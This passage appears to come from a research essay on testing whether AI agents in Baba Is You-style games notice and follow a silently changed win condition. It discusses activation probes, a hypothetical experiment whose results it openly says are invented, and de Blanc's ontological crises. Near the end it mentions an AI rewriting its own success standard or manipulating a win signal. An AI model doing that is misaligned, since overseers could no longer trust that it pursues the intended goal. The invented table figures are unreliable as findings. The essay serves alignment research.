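Another probe was used to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was better at predicting sequences of five or more moves before reasoning. After reasoning, the activations seemed to contain more information about the next move and less about the longer plan. The board also became harder to decode, with the accuracy of the decoded map falling from 75% to 60%.

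Finding information in activations does not prove that the model uses it. The researchers therefore copied activations from a run in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Copying them at one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers at once did. The information that guides the agent is evidently spread across layers, and the experiment does not show that the activations the probes read have any effect on their own.

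For a changing win condition, the main limitation is that the probe's "goal" category was the square marked G. A model told to avoid G might represent its location just as clearly. The probe also had no category for keys and was used on boards without them, so it can't show whether an agent that went to the key was treating it as a target.

A more useful probe would be trained on boards that always contain both the flag and the rock, where the flag wins in half the cases and the rock in the other half. The location of one symbol would not be enough, so the probe would have to learn which object the model is aiming for. After a switch, an experimenter could use the probe to check, before the agent moved, whether the activations indicated the flag or the rock as the target.

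### An experiment that would separate noticing from redirection

The following experiment is hypothetical, and its results are invented. It uses a small open board containing a flag, a rock and a ball. The whole board is visible so that exploration doesn't become the main difficulty. Arghal and colleagues set aside a version with hidden cells because their model, like the much stronger GPT-5.1, kept backtracking and heading into known dead ends.

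The agent is always told to win as many rounds as possible. A round ends when the agent touches an object or runs out of moves, and the game then reports whether it won. No words on the board state the rule. The objects change places every round, so an agent that repeats its earlier key presses will not keep reaching the same object.

1. In all 200 runs, the flag wins for the first ten rounds.
2. In 100 runs, the rock silently becomes the winning object from round 11. In the other 100, the flag keeps winning.
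3. The agent plays rounds 11 to 15, which give it time to discover any change.
4. In round 16, the experimenter records which object the agent touches.
5. Before revealing the result, the experimenter asks a copy of the agent which object now wins.

The copy keeps the question from influencing later rounds. Wang and colleagues similarly left their questions about the rule out of the agent's later context. Asking before the result appears also matters, because an agent that touched the rock by accident would otherwise learn the answer from the result before responding.

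Suppose the 100 runs with a switch turned out like this:

| Object named as winning | Touched the rock | Touched the flag | Touched the ball or nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 52 | 14 | 4 | 70 |
| Flag | 2 | 16 | 0 | 18 |
| Ball, or no answer | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 57 | 32 | 11 | 100 |

Suppose that in the 100 runs without a switch, the agent named the flag in 96, touched it in 93 of those, and touched nothing in the other three.

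The agent went to the flag in 32 of the 100 switched runs. Its movements alone could not show why, but its answers suggest that an outdated goal was not the cause in every run. In 16 of the 32, the agent still named the flag, so it had probably missed the change or dismissed the evidence. In two, it had no correct idea of the new rule. It named the rock and went to the flag anyway in only the remaining 14.

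The agent identified the new win condition in 70 runs and acted on it in 52 of them (74%). In the control, where nothing changed, it reached the object it correctly named in 93 of 96 runs (97%). In four of the 70 switched runs, the agent named the rock but reached neither the rock nor the flag, which is close to the control's rate of ordinary error. In another 14, or 20% (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 31%), it named the rock but touched the flag. No agent in the control named one object and touched another, so this rate is well above ordinary error.

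A second agent might also touch the rock in 57 runs but name it in only 58. The two agents would have the same overall score, but the second would have trouble discovering the new rule and almost no trouble following it.

The agent's answer may overstate what it knew when it chose the flag, because the question might prompt it to think about the rule for the first time. For an open model, the experimenter could check for this by using the probe described above to read the likely target before asking the question. An agent might also go back to the flag to see whether it has started winning again, so the experimenter should repeat the measurement over several rounds.

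Three further versions would help explain the 14 runs:

- **State the new rule openly.** Singh and colleagues did something similar when they disclosed the changes in AGNI. If the agent still went to the flag, ignorance could not be the reason.
- **State the rule and wipe the agent's memory of the earlier rounds.** If the visits to the flag then stopped, the earlier wins had probably caused them. If they continued, the agent may prefer flags because of its training. Swapping the flag and the rock in half the runs would check for this as well.
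- **Put a wall across the shortest path to the flag.** An agent that takes the long way round is treating the flag as a goal.

### Ontological crises

Some alignment researchers worry about a deeper kind of change, in which an agent revises its ontology (its model of what exists and how those things behave) and finds that its goal refers to things missing from the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

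de Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. The agent then has to translate its goal before it can plan.

Let *O*₀ be the old model, *O*₁ the new one, and *U* a function that gives each state in *O*₀ a value. de Blanc looks for a translation φ that maps each state in *O*₁ to one or more states in *O*₀. The value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)), averaged if φ is uncertain. A good translation makes the two models match as closely as possible in what each action does and what the agent sees.

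In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five positions. The best translation that de Blanc's program found matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. The right end therefore kept a value of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too demanding to compute for large models.

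Xu and colleagues say that BabaBench tests "ontological plasticity". But when ROCK IS WIN replaces FLAG IS WIN, the board still contains the same flags and rocks, and WIN still means the same thing. The objects have changed roles, but the categories are the same. This is a much smaller change than losing the categories in which the agent's goal was defined.

The two problems also call for different responses. An agent handles an ontological crisis well by preserving its goal when its concepts change, but a redirection test requires it to switch targets while its concepts stay the same. If an agent's goal is to reach the flag and only the win condition changes, the old and new models of how objects move are identical. The natural translation between them changes nothing, so an agent using de Blanc's method would keep going to the flag.

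The two cases are more alike if the agent's goal is to win. When the rule changes, winning no longer means reaching the flag, much as temperature in quantum physics is no longer simply the movement of atoms. Both cases test which description matched the agent's goal. This similarity is the best argument for extrapolating from the games. Experimenters also know exactly what changed in a game and when, which is a practical advantage.

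The game's rules determine what counts as winning, however, so an agent can find the right answer by experiment, whereas an agent in an ontological crisis may have no right answer to find. de Blanc had to judge the corridor result by intuition. An agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goal in terms of what it observes, such as a message that it has won. de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what people want, and the agent might manipulate it.

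Baba Is You also rewards players for rewriting the win condition. Outside the game, an AI system that replaced its own standard of success with an easier one would be a serious problem. High scores therefore don't show that an agent would follow its instructions as intended.

Failing one of these games is probably better evidence of how an agent will handle other rule changes than succeeding is. If an agent understands that reaching the rock now wins the game, and can reach it, but still goes to the flag, it is unlikely to handle a deeper change well. This inference holds only if the experimenter has ruled out simpler explanations. ARC-AGI-3 showed that much of an apparent failure can come from a harness that discards the agent's memory.

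A game could come closer to a real ontological crisis by breaking up the object the goal refers to. Suppose an agent's goal is to reach the flag, and partway through a level the pole and the cloth separate and move independently. "Reach the flag" could now mean reaching the pole, the cloth, or both, and the rules don't specify which. This would show how the agent extends its goal to a case the goal never covered, which none of the existing tests measures.
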